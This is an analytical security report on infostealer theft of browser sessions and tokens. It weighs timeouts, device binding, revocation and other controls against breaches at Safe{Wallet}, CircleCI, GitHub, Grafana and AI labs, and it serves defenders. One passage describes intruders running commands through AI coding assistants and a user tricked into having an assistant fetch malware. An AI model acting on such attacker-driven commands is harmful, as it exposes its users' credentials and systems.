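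Google did not name any developer platform that uses DBSC in its launch announcements, so a customer of a build service should ask whether the service binds its own sessions, on which browsers, and what happens when binding fails. Even if the browser and the identity provider both support DBSC, the build service can still issue an ordinary cookie that lasts for weeks.

### Google's reported fall in session theft

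Ackerman and colleagues write that Google has seen a "significant reduction in session theft" for sessions protected by an early version of DBSC. They give no figure and do not explain how Google identified thefts or what it compared the protected sessions with. Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* calls the reduction "measurable" but also gives no figure.

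The claim is plausible, because a cookie that expires in minutes is of little use to most buyers of stolen sessions. But DBSC may have helped less than the result suggests. If Google counts only sessions that turn up on another computer, it will miss an intruder who works through the victim's laptop. If thieves move on to people whose browsers lack DBSC, theft will fall among protected sessions but may not fall overall. Protected users also have newer computers with security chips, and might have had fewer infections even without DBSC.

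Google could use its control groups to answer some of these questions. If it assigns Macs to them at random, the two groups should be similar at the start, and the company could compare the number of hijacked accounts in each, including those hijacked by malware that never left the laptop. Rick Byers of the Chrome project said in the Chromestatus discussion in February that he hoped Google would publish case studies of what it had learned. A study that gave the number of accounts and thefts in each group would be much more useful than describing the result as "significant".

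## How long a stolen session stays useful

Device binding can cut the life of a copied cookie to minutes. Without it, a copy works for as long as the service accepts the original, which could be an hour or several months.

Most services limit sessions in two ways. An absolute timeout ends a session a fixed time after sign-in, even if the user is active, and an idle timeout ends it after a period without activity. Suppose the build service has an absolute timeout of 12 hours and an idle timeout of one hour. The engineer signs in at 9:00, makes her last click before lunch at 12:30 and comes back at 13:45. Her session ended at 13:30, so she has to sign in again. If she had worked without a break, it would have lasted until 21:00.

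An idle timeout gives limited protection against session theft. Under NIST's guidelines, any activity in a session restarts the idle clock, and the server can't tell from an ordinary cookie whether that activity is the engineer's or an intruder's. The timeout therefore helps only if the engineer has stopped working and the intruder hasn't started using the session. An intruder who loads a page every half hour can keep the session alive through the engineer's lunch and evening, until it reaches its absolute time limit.

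If a program holds tokens instead of a cookie, a thief who copied only the access token loses access when that token expires. A thief who also copied the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until the refresh token expires or the service revokes it.

### The limits NIST sets

The current limits, in NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, depend on the strength of the sign-in.

| Level | Sign-in | Absolute timeout | Idle timeout |
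|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor is enough | 30 days, recommended | Optional |
| AAL2 | Two factors | 24 hours, recommended | 1 hour, recommended |
| AAL3 | A phishing-resistant key that cannot leave its hardware, with a PIN, fingerprint or password | 12 hours, mandatory | 15 minutes, recommended |

After an idle timeout, AAL2 lets the user resume the session with just a password or a fingerprint, while AAL3 requires the full sign-in again. Organisations that use device binding can extend the limits, but a bound session must still end eventually.

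The previous edition was stricter at the middle level, AAL2. OpenID Foundation Japan's copy of that edition, *4. Authenticator Assurance Levels*, requires users at this level to sign in again every 12 hours and after 30 minutes without activity.

NIST designed these timeouts mainly for cases where an attacker gets hold of a device that is still signed in. NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, guidance written for the previous edition, says that making users sign in again reduces that risk. A one-hour idle limit makes sense for a laptop left on a train, but it does much less against someone who has a copy of the cookie, because they can keep the session active from another country.

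NIST's report on protecting tokens, IR 8587, sets much shorter limits. Access and identity tokens should last no more than an hour, and services must reject expired ones, according to *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026). NIST (2026) published the final version of this voluntary guidance, which it worked on with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, on 15 September.

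In the 2025 draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid also recommended that a refresh token issued to a person not outlast the limits in the table. At AAL3, a thief would then have at most one hour with only an access token, or 12 hours with the refresh token as well. For high-risk applications, Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggested single-use tokens.

### Ending a session early

Revocation doesn't wait for a timeout, but with single sign-on it has to reach every application separately, because the engineer's session at the build service continues when her session at the identity provider ends. NIST's guidelines allow the two to share warnings. Suppose antivirus software finds an infostealer on her laptop at 10:00:

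1. The antivirus software reports the infection to the identity provider.
2. The identity provider ends its own session with her and stops renewing her tokens.
3. It sends a message to each connected application, telling it to end her sessions there.
4. The build service deletes its record of her session, and the intruder's next request leads to a sign-in page.

Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* describes a product that receives reports from other companies' security tools through a common standard, the Shared Signals Framework, and checks a session again when its network address or device changes. If a session looks stolen, administrators can use Universal Logout to end the user's sessions across applications.

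Step 4 fails if the application can't act on the message. It may also fail if the application accepts signed tokens without checking with a central server, because then there is no record to delete. A one-hour token issued at 9:55 could keep working until 10:55, even if the identity provider raised the alarm at 10:00. For such systems, Galluzzo and Regenscheid rely on short-lived tokens and on refusing to renew them, so the provider doesn't have to make every access token revocable. They also recommend two draft standards for faster revocation.

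The draft required the provider to be able to end a session after a suspected theft, and to reject any access or refresh token connected with that session until the user had signed in again. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) lists revocation among the subjects of the final report.

### If the thief needs eight minutes

A timeout helps less if the thief acts quickly. In 27 confirmed infostealer cases on its customers' computers, the security company Elastic found that attackers logged in with stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection, according to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in*.

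The eight-minute average covers stolen credentials of all kinds, including passwords, so it may not be right for sessions alone. It is also measured from the infection, and malware needs some time to find and send a cookie, so the delay between copying and use was probably shorter. With only 27 cases, a few slow attackers could have raised the average a good deal. Still, it is a reasonable starting point for a calculation.

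Suppose a session lasts *L* minutes and nobody can extend it. Malware copies the cookie once, at a random moment, and the thief needs *d* minutes to start using it. The time left on the copy is equally likely to be anything from zero to *L*, so the chance that it expires before the thief can use it is *d/L*. With a delay of eight minutes, that chance is about 1 per cent (8/720) for a 12-hour session and about 53 per cent (8/15) for a 15-minute one.

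Under the same assumptions, a copy lasts long enough to use with probability (*L − d*)/*L*, and it then has (*L − d*)/2 minutes left on average. Multiplying the two gives the thief's average time inside, counting failed thefts as zero, which is (*L − d*)²/(2*L*) minutes.

| Absolute timeout | Chance that the copy expires before use | Average time inside per theft |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 53% | 1.6 minutes |
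| 1 hour | 13% | 23 minutes |
| 12 hours | 1.1% | 5 hours 52 minutes |
| 24 hours | 0.6% | 11 hours 52 minutes |
| 30 days | 0.02% | 15 days |

A one-hour session limit stops few thieves from getting in, but it gives them minutes instead of hours to look around. The shorter time matters if the intruder has to read internal documents to find anything valuable, but much less if a program can create a production token in the first few seconds.

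The 53 per cent in the top row applies only to a session that ends after 15 minutes even while the engineer is working. NIST's strictest level sets a 15-minute idle timeout, which her own clicks keep restarting, so the top row does not show the benefit of following that level.

The 53 per cent is also the highest share possible with an average delay of eight minutes. Suppose nine thieves in ten need two minutes and the tenth needs 62. The average is still eight, but only 22 per cent of the copies from 15-minute sessions now expire first, because the slow thief's last 47 minutes fall after any such session has ended. For 12-hour sessions the share stays at 1.1 per cent.

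The calculation does not hold if malware stays on the laptop. The malware copies each session as it begins, not at a random moment, so the intruder starts with the full 15 minutes every time. Even with an eight-minute delay, the intruder has access for seven minutes out of every 15. After the first theft the intruder is presumably ready, and if each new cookie arrives within ten seconds, they have access about 99 per cent of the time. Shortening the session further only makes the malware copy more often.

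### Sessions for sale

Many thieves are much slower than the ones Elastic observed, because they buy sessions that somebody else stole. On 2 August 2026, someone posted 7 GB of infostealer data on Telegram as a free sample to attract paying customers. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta searched it for session tokens and counted those that had not yet expired on the day of the release. It published its results in early September, according to ID.nl's *Duizenden gestolen AI-sessietokens gevonden*.

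| Provider | Unique tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 50% |

The Google and Microsoft tokens open all of a user's services at those companies, while Cursor makes a programming tool. Okta says many of the AI-related tokens were still valid months after the malware collected them.

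Okta appears to have relied on the expiry dates and doesn't report trying the tokens, so some of the 164 may already have stopped working. A service can revoke a session without changing the expiry date in the thief's copy. The gap between Google and Anthropic could mean that Anthropic's sessions are shorter, or that the Anthropic tokens in this sample were older. A free sample may also contain tokens that paying customers didn't want. Even so, the results suggest that a session lasting months gives criminals enough time to steal, package, sell and use it. A 12-hour limit would prevent most of that trade, though it would do little to stop a thief who acts within eight minutes.

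Okta found many signed tokens that lasted from a few minutes to an hour, but malware can steal the refresh tokens that renew them.

In August 2026 Anthropic revoked the sessions of customers whose accounts for its AI model Claude had been taken over by criminals using infostealers. This signed the customers out, and Anthropic also removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*. The accounts did not belong to Anthropic's staff, and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* reports that the attackers had not exploited a flaw in Anthropic's systems.

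Signing everyone out ended the stolen sessions immediately, regardless of how much time they had left. Anthropic warned customers that this did not remove the malware, and told them to scan their computers before doing anything else. A customer who signed back in on an infected computer could have the new session stolen the same way. Anthropic named six families of malware, mostly on Windows, and said the infections usually came from unofficial downloads or malicious apps, and one customer traced his to a pirated game.

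### Twelve-hour sessions at Safe{Wallet}

In 2025 a 12-hour session limit failed to protect Safe{Wallet}, a company whose software controlled very large sums of money. On its website, several people must approve a cryptocurrency transfer before it goes through. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit used the site to move customers' funds out of offline storage. The dates below come from Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, a reconstruction based on other investigators' findings.

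| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | The attackers register the web address that their malware will contact |
| 4 February | Malware disguised as a stock-trading project infects a Safe{Wallet} developer's Mac |
| 5 February | The attackers enter Safe{Wallet}'s Amazon cloud with the developer's active session tokens, and fail to register a second factor of their own |
| 5–17 February | The attackers explore the Amazon environment |
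| 17 February | Investigators' first confirmed sign of traffic between the Amazon environment and the attackers' control server |
| 19 February | An archived copy of Safe{Wallet}'s website contains malicious code |
| 21 February | Bybit's staff approve an altered transfer, and the attackers take about $1.5 billion |

The developer was one of very few employees with such extensive access, according to Safe{Wallet}'s statement in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist*. The attackers probably used social engineering to get the developer to download the project. Safe{Wallet} blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that a Microsoft analyst also linked to the CircleCI breach.

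The attackers connected to the developer's Amazon account through ExpressVPN, a commercial VPN. Their requests also listed the operating system as Kali Linux, which is made for security testing, although the developer used a Mac. This suggests the attackers were using copied tokens on another machine. The change of network and operating system might have exposed them, but a check on the time of day would not have, because they timed their activity to fit the developer's working hours.

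The tokens lasted 12 hours, the same absolute limit that NIST requires at its highest level. Yet the attackers moved around the Amazon environment from 5 February until at least 17 February, so a single token can't explain their access. They most likely stole tokens repeatedly. Malware on the Mac could have taken a new one whenever the developer signed in, which would also explain why the attackers worked when the developer did. Safe{Wallet} said the attackers deleted their malware and the Mac's record of typed commands, which may be why no public account shows exactly how they renewed their access.

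The attackers' failed attempt on 5 February to register their own second factor on the developer's account suggests they knew 12 hours would not be enough. If it had worked, they might no longer have needed to steal sessions. Elastic says it failed because Amazon doesn't let temporary tokens make such changes unless the user obtained them with a second factor. That is hard to reconcile with Elastic's description of the developer's tokens as secured by multi-factor authentication, and Elastic lists how the developer obtained them as unknown. The attackers had to find another way to keep their access. By 17 February they may have had one, because they could now control something inside the Amazon environment. From then on, ending the developer's session would probably not have removed them.

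The attackers then replaced part of the website's code with code that activated only for transfers from Bybit's wallet and from an address belonging to the attackers. On 21 February Bybit's staff signed what looked like an ordinary transfer, and the code sent the money elsewhere. The attackers removed the code afterwards. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* argues that a delay on large withdrawals, or a preview of where the money would go, might have prevented the theft. Either check could have worked regardless of how the attackers got in.

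The accounts differ on the order of some events and on how the final transfer began. In Elastic's timeline, the attackers entered the Amazon environment on 5 February and explored it afterwards. The Hacker News describes the malware exploring that environment and hijacking sessions, apparently in that order. Wilson Center says that Bybit began the final transfer as a routine one and the malicious code changed it. Elastic's overview says that the attackers began a fraudulent transaction, although its introduction calls the transaction routine. Wilson Center's version seems more likely, because the code was designed to wait for a transfer from Bybit's wallet. In every version, the attackers' access outlasted the 12-hour tokens by many days, so these differences don't affect the point about timeouts.

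### CircleCI's six days

At CircleCI, the infection happened on a Friday. The intruder's first recorded access was the following Monday, and the intruder stole customers' secrets that Thursday, six days after the infection. The effect of a timeout would have depended heavily on which of the three possible explanations is correct.

If the intruder used one cookie copied on the Friday, a 24-hour limit would have ended the session by Saturday, two days before the intruder's first recorded access. A one-hour idle timeout would probably also have ended it over the weekend, unless somebody was using it. If the malware copied the cookie on Monday instead, the 24-hour limit would have ended that session by Tuesday. The intruder might have hurried and taken the secrets on Monday, but would have had less time to find the databases and the encryption keys. NIST's 30-day limit for weaker sign-ins would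 not have ended the session in time in either case.

If malware copied a new cookie each time the engineer signed in, CircleCI would have been in the same position as Safe{Wallet}. A daily limit on session length would have made the intruder wait for her next sign-in, and with a 15-minute limit the malware would have had to copy cookies more often. Revoking sessions would have helped only after someone had removed the malware or taken the laptop away, and CircleCI had no warning until a customer reported suspicious activity a week after the theft.

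The third possibility is that the intruder used the session on Monday to generate a production token that still worked on Thursday. The session limit would then have made very little difference, because generating a token may take only seconds. If production tokens had expired after an hour, the intruder would have needed a working session on Thursday to generate another. A 12-hour session limit and a one-hour token limit together could have prevented access on Thursday, while either one alone might not have.

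Ending a stolen session may not cancel the tokens created in it. If CircleCI had ended the engineer's session but left her production tokens active, the intruder could have kept using them. A company therefore needs to know which tokens were created in a stolen session before it can cancel them all.

### The cost of signing in more often

If every session lasted only 15 minutes, an engineer would have to sign in about 32 times in an eight-hour day. At 20 seconds per sign-in, she would lose around 11 minutes a day, and she would probably lose more than that to the interruptions.

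Requiring an engineer to sign in every 15 minutes also has security drawbacks. Signing in would become automatic, so a false page asking for her password would surprise her less. If her employer uses one-time codes, an attacker would also have many more chances to relay one. These problems matter much less if the employer requires hardware keys, because the false page then gets nothing useful.

Single sign-on can remove much of the inconvenience of short sessions. The build service's session can end every 15 minutes while the identity provider's session lasts all day and renews it without prompting the engineer. That limits a thief who has only the build service's cookie, but an infostealer usually takes every cookie in the browser, including the identity provider's.

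Revocation and step-up checks avoid most of these drawbacks, because they interrupt people only when something looks wrong or when an action is dangerous. NIST's guidelines and the draft of IR 8587 partly reflect this trade-off by letting organisations lengthen sessions or tokens that have other protection. The argument for step-up checks is stronger, because revocation depends on somebody noticing the theft, and the attackers at Safe{Wallet} went unnoticed until the money had gone. Requiring a touch of a hardware key before each new production token works even if nobody suspects anything, and takes only a few seconds a day for an engineer who needs two tokens.

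A company whose sessions last 30 days should still shorten them. With 12-hour sessions, each engineer signs in roughly once a day, and a token copied once works for about six hours on average, down from about 15 days. Shortening sessions from 12 hours to 15 minutes adds about 31 sign-ins a day for each engineer, and malware that copies each new session would still have access for nearly all of the working day.

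## What malware can still do while it stays on the laptop

Short sessions and device binding make a copied session less useful, but an intruder working through the engineer's laptop can use the original session. LAPSUS$ did this at Okta's support contractor in 2022, using remote desktop software on a signed-in computer.

Suppose the build service uses DBSC, checks the network address on every request and accepts only company-managed computers. Malware on the engineer's laptop opens the dashboard in a hidden browser window, and the browser attaches her cookie. If the cookie has expired, the browser uses a signature from the security chip to get a new one, as it would for her. The request passes the other two checks because it comes from the office network and the laptop holds the certificate that identifies it as company-managed.

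Some malware gives the intruder only part of this. *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign*, a summary of research by Trend Micro, describes criminals distributing an infostealer together with GhostSocks, a program that turns an infected Windows computer into a relay for other people's traffic. An intruder who sends a copied cookie through the relay appears to connect from the engineer's IP address but is still using another computer. The table compares the three situations, assuming a bound cookie that lasts ten minutes.

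| Check | Copied cookie on the intruder's computer | Copied cookie, relayed through the laptop | Intruder controls the laptop's browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Usually blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Company-managed device, on every request | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Device binding | Allowed for up to ten minutes | Allowed for up to ten minutes | Allowed |
| Touch of a hardware key | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed only if the engineer touches the key |

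Device binding guarantees that the private key cannot leave the laptop's chip, even if the laptop is infected. But malware running under the engineer's account can still use the key to sign without her asking. A valid signature therefore shows that the renewal used her laptop's key, but not whether she or the malware requested it.

The intruder can act only while the laptop is on, but an hour may be enough to add an SSH key to the engineer's account or create an access token. Either may then work from any computer.

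### Commands sent through coding assistants

AI coding assistants such as Claude Code run commands and read files on the user's computer, so an intruder who gains access to the computer can use them to do the same. Elastic's study of infostealer cases, the source of the eight-minute average, also documented two such intrusions, according to Help Net Security. On a Windows computer, an attacker who had connected remotely used Claude Code to prepare tools and open a hidden connection to an outside server. On a Mac, commands run through the ChatGPT desktop app read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then opened the user's saved passwords.

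Neither case shows a flaw in the assistant, because the attacker already had access to the computer. The assistant is useful to the attacker because it is a familiar program that runs commands all day. Mike Nichols of Elastic said that an abused agent's activity "looks exactly like the employee who installed it". Elastic sells software for detecting unusual activity, but the difficulty is real, because a security program that blocked every command from a coding assistant would also stop the engineer's work.

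Attackers more often used ordinary remote support software. Elastic confirmed 23 cases of abuse, most often involving ScreenConnect, a legitimate product for IT staff. In one campaign, a fake digital invitation led to a hidden installation that connected to the attacker's server.

Malware can also reach a laptop through an AI coding assistant. In April 2026, the security company Field Effect handled an incident in which malicious commands ran through a Cursor session using Claude Code. Someone had apparently tricked the user into having the assistant download AMOS, an infostealer for Macs.

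Some malware can both steal a session and operate through the laptop. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Gemini and Claude Code Sites Spread Infostealers Through SEO Poisoning* describes an infostealer, spread through fake installation pages for coding tools, that also lets its operators run any command on the victim's computer. They could collect cookies first and take over the machine later if a bound cookie had expired.

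### Credentials outside the browser

DBSC protects cookies in a browser, but engineers also use command-line tools and editors, which often save their own credentials in files or in the operating system's password store. Most of these credentials have safer forms, but the engineer's employer has to choose them and the service has to support them.

| Credential on the laptop | Can hardware hold it? | Is there a short-lived form? |
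|---|---|---|
| Command-line token, such as the one GitHub's tool saves | Rarely; the service would have to support a method such as DPoP | Yes; some GitHub tokens expire after eight hours, but a refresh token can renew them |
| SSH key | Yes; a hardware security key can hold it and require a touch | Yes; an SSH certificate can expire within hours |
| Cloud credential file | Partly; a chip can hold a key that obtains temporary credentials, but malware can copy those | Yes; the large cloud providers all issue temporary credentials |
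| Package-publishing token | Partly; the package site can require a hardware key when a person publishes | Yes; some sites give approved build services a temporary credential for each release |
| Sign-in file of an AI coding assistant | Rarely; the AI provider would have to support it | Sometimes, but saved refresh tokens and API keys can last much longer |

As in the browser, malware can't copy a key held in hardware, but if the chip holding an SSH key signs without a touch, the malware can open connections with that key for as long as the laptop is on. Requiring a touch for every connection restricts the malware much more, but is somewhat inconvenient for an engineer who opens fifty connections a day.

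Malware has recently begun to target the assistants' sign-in files specifically. On 15 October 2026 the security company Symantec reported that new versions of Aoki, an infostealer first seen earlier in the year, steal keys and tokens for Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, Gemini and other coding assistants, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Earlier versions mainly targeted browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. Besides running up the victim's bill, a thief may be able to use the stolen keys and tokens to open code repositories, cloud services and build systems connected to the developer's account.

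Many AI assistants connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the configuration files for these connections can contain passwords or API keys. Gen Digital, which sells consumer security software, points out that some connections use short-lived credentials, protected storage or a fresh approval from the user, so a stolen file does not automatically give an attacker access to every tool it lists.

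Little public evidence yet shows what criminals have done with credentials taken by Aoki. Isshiki, in *AIコーディングのAPIキーが狙われている*, notes that Symantec gave no number of victims and did not show how anyone had used the stolen AI credentials. A week later, Check Point, another security company, described what appears to be the same malware under the name Aokigahara. Clubic's *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* reports that Check Point found the malware also takes Git, SSH and cloud credentials, but could not confirm that anyone had resold or reused the stolen accounts. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) describes another infostealer, available for rent, with a module for eight AI development tools that its makers presumably expect customers to pay for.

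### GitHub's 3,800 repositories

In May 2026, malware on one employee's device led to the theft of about 3,800 of GitHub's own repositories. The malware came in an extension, or add-on, for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told Help Net Security that VS Code extensions can reach everything on a developer's machine, including cloud and SSH keys (*TeamPCP breached GitHub's internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension*).

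The chain began a week earlier at TanStack, whose code many web developers use. On 11 May attackers published malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. These versions stole credentials from anyone who installed them. The victims included a developer of Nx Console, a VS Code extension with 2.2 million installations. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) reports that a malicious version of Nx Console appeared on Microsoft's extension marketplace at 12:30 UTC on 18 May and stayed there for 18 minutes.

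The poisoned version looked and worked like the real one, but it also ran a single command when the editor started. The command was disguised as routine set-up and fetched a hidden package from Nx's own GitHub repository. The package could steal credentials for GitHub, npm and Amazon's cloud, data from the password manager 1Password, and Claude Code's configuration.

GitHub detected the compromise the same day. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) says the company removed the extension, isolated the device and spent Monday and Tuesday replacing its most important secrets. TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the attack, claimed about 3,800 repositories, and GitHub called that figure "directionally consistent" with its findings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) says the repositories contained source code and internal configuration data. Some also held excerpts from customers'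 support requests. GitHub had found no sign that the attackers had reached customers' own repositories.

On 26 May GitHub announced that it was also replacing signing keys, including the one for GitHub Enterprise Server, which customers run on their own machines. Administrators had to install the new public key themselves, or their servers would reject later updates. GitHub said all the software it was hosting was valid and described the change as a precaution. It did not say whether the attackers had obtained the old key.

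GitHub promised a fuller report at the end of its investigation, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026. In its May statements, GitHub did not say which credential the attackers used to copy the repositories. Sophos, a security company working from public statements and press reports, says the extension harvested secrets and access tokens from the employee's device. A stolen token is therefore likely, but it is not clear which one. TechNadu's *3,800 Internal GitHub Repositories Lost Due to Malicious Nx Console* links the incident to GitHub's command-line tool, but this may be a reference to the earlier theft at Nx.

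It is hard to say which control failed without knowing which credential the attackers took. Device binding with DBSC could have cut them off within minutes if they copied a browser cookie, but it would have made no difference if they took a command-line token. A 12-hour limit on the token might not have helped much either, since GitHub began responding on the day the poisoned extension appeared. Limiting the credential to the repositories the employee needed would have reduced the loss in either case.

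### Tokens that outlasted the first response

The TanStack packages also stole credentials that attackers used days later. On 22 May, an intruder copied about 170 private repositories from CrowdSec, a French security company, using an OAuth token from the GitHub account of an employee who had just left. The company had kept his access open so that he could finish some work. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that CrowdSec traced the theft to malware on his laptop from the TanStack attack.

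CrowdSec removed the account on 25 May, three days too late, and learned of the theft only after the code appeared on a forum in September. The GitHub logs that CrowdSec could check had no record of the token, although GitHub's support staff later traced its history. The company had already closed the employee's other accounts, including those for Amazon's cloud. Closing the GitHub account on the day he left would have prevented this theft. A token that expired after a day and had no refresh token to renew it would probably have prevented it too.

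Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, responded to the same attack within days but missed one credential. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) gives these times in UTC:

| Date in May 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May, 19:21 | Malicious code runs on Grafana's build machines and leaks credentials; Grafana replaces those it believes are affected |
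| 14 May, 07:21 | The attacker makes a first malicious change using grafana-delivery-bot, an automated account |
| 14 May, 13:28 | The attacker starts copying repositories |
| 15 May, 20:57 | The attacker publishes a ransom demand |
| 16 May, 08:30 | Grafana's security team learns of the demand |
| 16 May, 19:33 | Grafana finishes suspending or replacing all the credentials it knows are affected |

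The attacker copied all of Grafana's repositories. The security team learned of this from the ransom demand, about 43 hours after the copying began. Grafana refused to pay. It says the attacker didn't alter its codebase, although its timeline records malicious changes that staff had to reverse. Mandiant reported more narrowly that it saw no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public code or in the repositories Grafana uses to deliver software to users, which is consistent with both statements.

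Grafana had believed its first replacement of credentials was complete. Cloudflare made a similar mistake in 2023. *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributed the Microsoft incident to compromised credentials that someone had forgotten to change. Large companies have too many credentials to list reliably in a hurry. Grafana has since introduced a token broker, a service that gives each job a short-lived token with only the permissions that job needs. A stolen token then expires even if nobody remembers to cancel it.

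Attackers can also use a stolen token to create access that still works after the owner replaces the token. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a campaign that began on 10 November, in which an attacker used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts. The attacker's malware ran in automated jobs in more than 1,800 repositories and sent back their secrets. It also created long-lived Amazon keys and changed the sign-in rules of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so that jobs in the compromised repository could still get in after the owner replaced every token. Owners have to find and undo these changes one by one, and the attacker deleted the job logs within a minute.

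The security company SOCRadar warns that if an engineer replaces her credentials while the malware is still on her laptop, it can steal the new ones too. She should therefore hand in the laptop first, then replace her credentials from a clean computer.

### Controlling extensions and packages

An employer can allow only approved extensions and packages, and can wait before installing new versions. A list of approved extensions could easily have included Nx Console, a legitimate product. But delaying every update by 24 hours would have kept the poisoned version out, because the marketplace offered it for only 18 minutes.

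Raphael Silva of Aikido told The Hacker News that editors install updates automatically and that marketplaces impose no waiting period. He said automatic updates exist because most developers never update anything by hand and would otherwise run old versions with known flaws. Delaying updates by a day also delays security fixes, so someone has to spot the urgent ones and let them through. Someone also has to keep the list of approved extensions up to date.

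Developers can also run malicious code without installing an extension or a package. Microsoft found projects containing a settings file that makes VS Code run a command once the developer opens and trusts the folder. A North Korean group sends such projects to developers as coding tests for fake jobs, according to Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* (2026). The group also puts a backdoor in the project's code, in case the developer uses another editor or opens the folder in a restricted mode. An approved list of extensions would not stop the settings file or the backdoor.

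### A second laptop for production

An engineer with production access can keep a second computer that she uses only to create production tokens and work on live systems, while she reads email, browses the web and writes code on her everyday laptop. The production service has to block the everyday laptop, or malware there could sign in to the service through her existing session.

With this arrangement, the malware at CircleCI would have had access to the engineer's email and perhaps some source code, but not to a session that could generate a production token. There are fewer ways to infect the second machine because the engineer installs almost nothing on it.

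The company has to buy and maintain a second computer for each such engineer, who has to switch machines whenever something breaks in production. That is tolerable for twenty people but hard to justify for two thousand. It also tempts engineers to take shortcuts, such as signing in to the same browser profile on both computers. If the profile copies saved passwords between them, the two computers give little separation. Password copying of this kind was the likely weakness behind Okta's 2023 breach.

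A second laptop doesn't protect source code, because engineers need the code on the machine where they write it. GitHub could have kept its production systems on separate computers and still lost 3,800 repositories.

### Moving development off the laptop

In a remote development environment, the code and most of the tools are on a company server, and the engineer's editor connects to it. A poisoned package installed there runs on the server, where it can't read the cookies in her laptop's browser. The company can delete the environment every evening, along with any ordinary malware inside it, and start a clean one in the morning.

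The company pays for the servers and the people who run them, and the engineer needs a good connection. Some editor extensions still run on the laptop, so some risk may remain there. If malware controls the laptop, it can send keystrokes to the remote environment while she is connected.

The environment also needs credentials to fetch code and run tests, and malware can steal them there. Something similar happened at Grafana, where the malicious TanStack code ran on build machines and leaked the credentials it found without infecting an engineer's laptop. Moving the work to a server therefore helps most if the server holds only short-lived tokens with narrow permissions.

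### Detecting the intruder

Endpoint detection software watches what programs do on a computer and warns the security team about suspicious behaviour. It can catch malware that got past every other control, and the team can then isolate the laptop, which immediately ends any attack that depends on the laptop. People have to investigate the alerts, including at weekends, and developers set off many false alarms because they routinely run new programs and scripts.

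CircleCI's antivirus software missed the malware on its engineer's laptop, and newer methods can also be hard to detect. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file hidden in a coding test. Security engines did not detect it for several days after someone first submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners. The file contained valid settings for a code editor, so a scanner looking for known malware had little to recognise.

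Even prompt detection may come too late. GitHub found its infected device on the day the poisoned extension appeared, but the attackers still stole thousands of repositories. A code-hosting service can also look for unusual downloads, whichever machine the requests come from. An employee who normally downloads five repositories a week has no obvious reason to download 3,800 in a day, and the service could pause the downloads after fifty and ask a colleague to approve the rest.

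## Whether these controls would close the route at AI labs

Attackers have infected computers at AI labs and stolen employees' credentials, but no lab appears to have reported a theft like the one at CircleCI, where an intruder used an engineer's stolen session token to reach production systems. The thefts that labs have disclosed mostly involve code repositories.

### Two infected devices at OpenAI

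The malicious TanStack packages behind the thefts at CrowdSec and Grafana also ran on two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers accessed some of the internal code repositories the two employees could open and stole "limited credential material" from them. OpenAI isolated the affected systems, revoked user sessions, replaced every credential in those repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials, or that the attackers had reached customers' data or production systems.

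The repositories also held the certificates that show an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI replaced them as a precaution, and Mac users had until 12 June to update their apps. It had already replaced its Mac certificates in April, after an automated job that signed its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a software library. The Hacker News (2026) attributes that version to a North Korean group, UNC1069. The Axios attack reached OpenAI's build system without going through an employee's laptop.

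After the Axios attack, OpenAI began setting its computers to refuse newly published packages. It was rolling out the change in stages, and the two infected devices did not have it yet. OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download. An attacker who poisons a popular package doesn't need to target a particular computer, so a staged rollout leaves a way in until every device has the new settings.

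OpenAI does not say whether the malware copied browser sessions, and revoking sessions is a sensible precaution either way. According to The Hacker News, malware from the same campaign collected SSH keys, environment variables and other credentials that programs use, which device binding in the browser would not have protected. The attack also affected one developer's device at Mistral AI, a French lab. The attackers offered to sell what they said was about 5 GB of Mistral's source code for $25,000, while Mistral said it had no evidence of a breach of its infrastructure.

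### Meta's repositories and OpenAI's forum

In autumn 2026, attackers used a Meta employee's stolen credential to access some of the company's GitHub repositories. According to Cybernews' *Personal data stolen from Meta's GitHub*, they took code and personal information about roughly 1,500 people, most of them Meta employees in the United States. Meta said nobody had breached its internal systems, but it had to replace the secrets it found in the repositories. It has not said whether the stolen credential was a password, a session or a token, so outsiders cannot tell which control would have stopped the theft.

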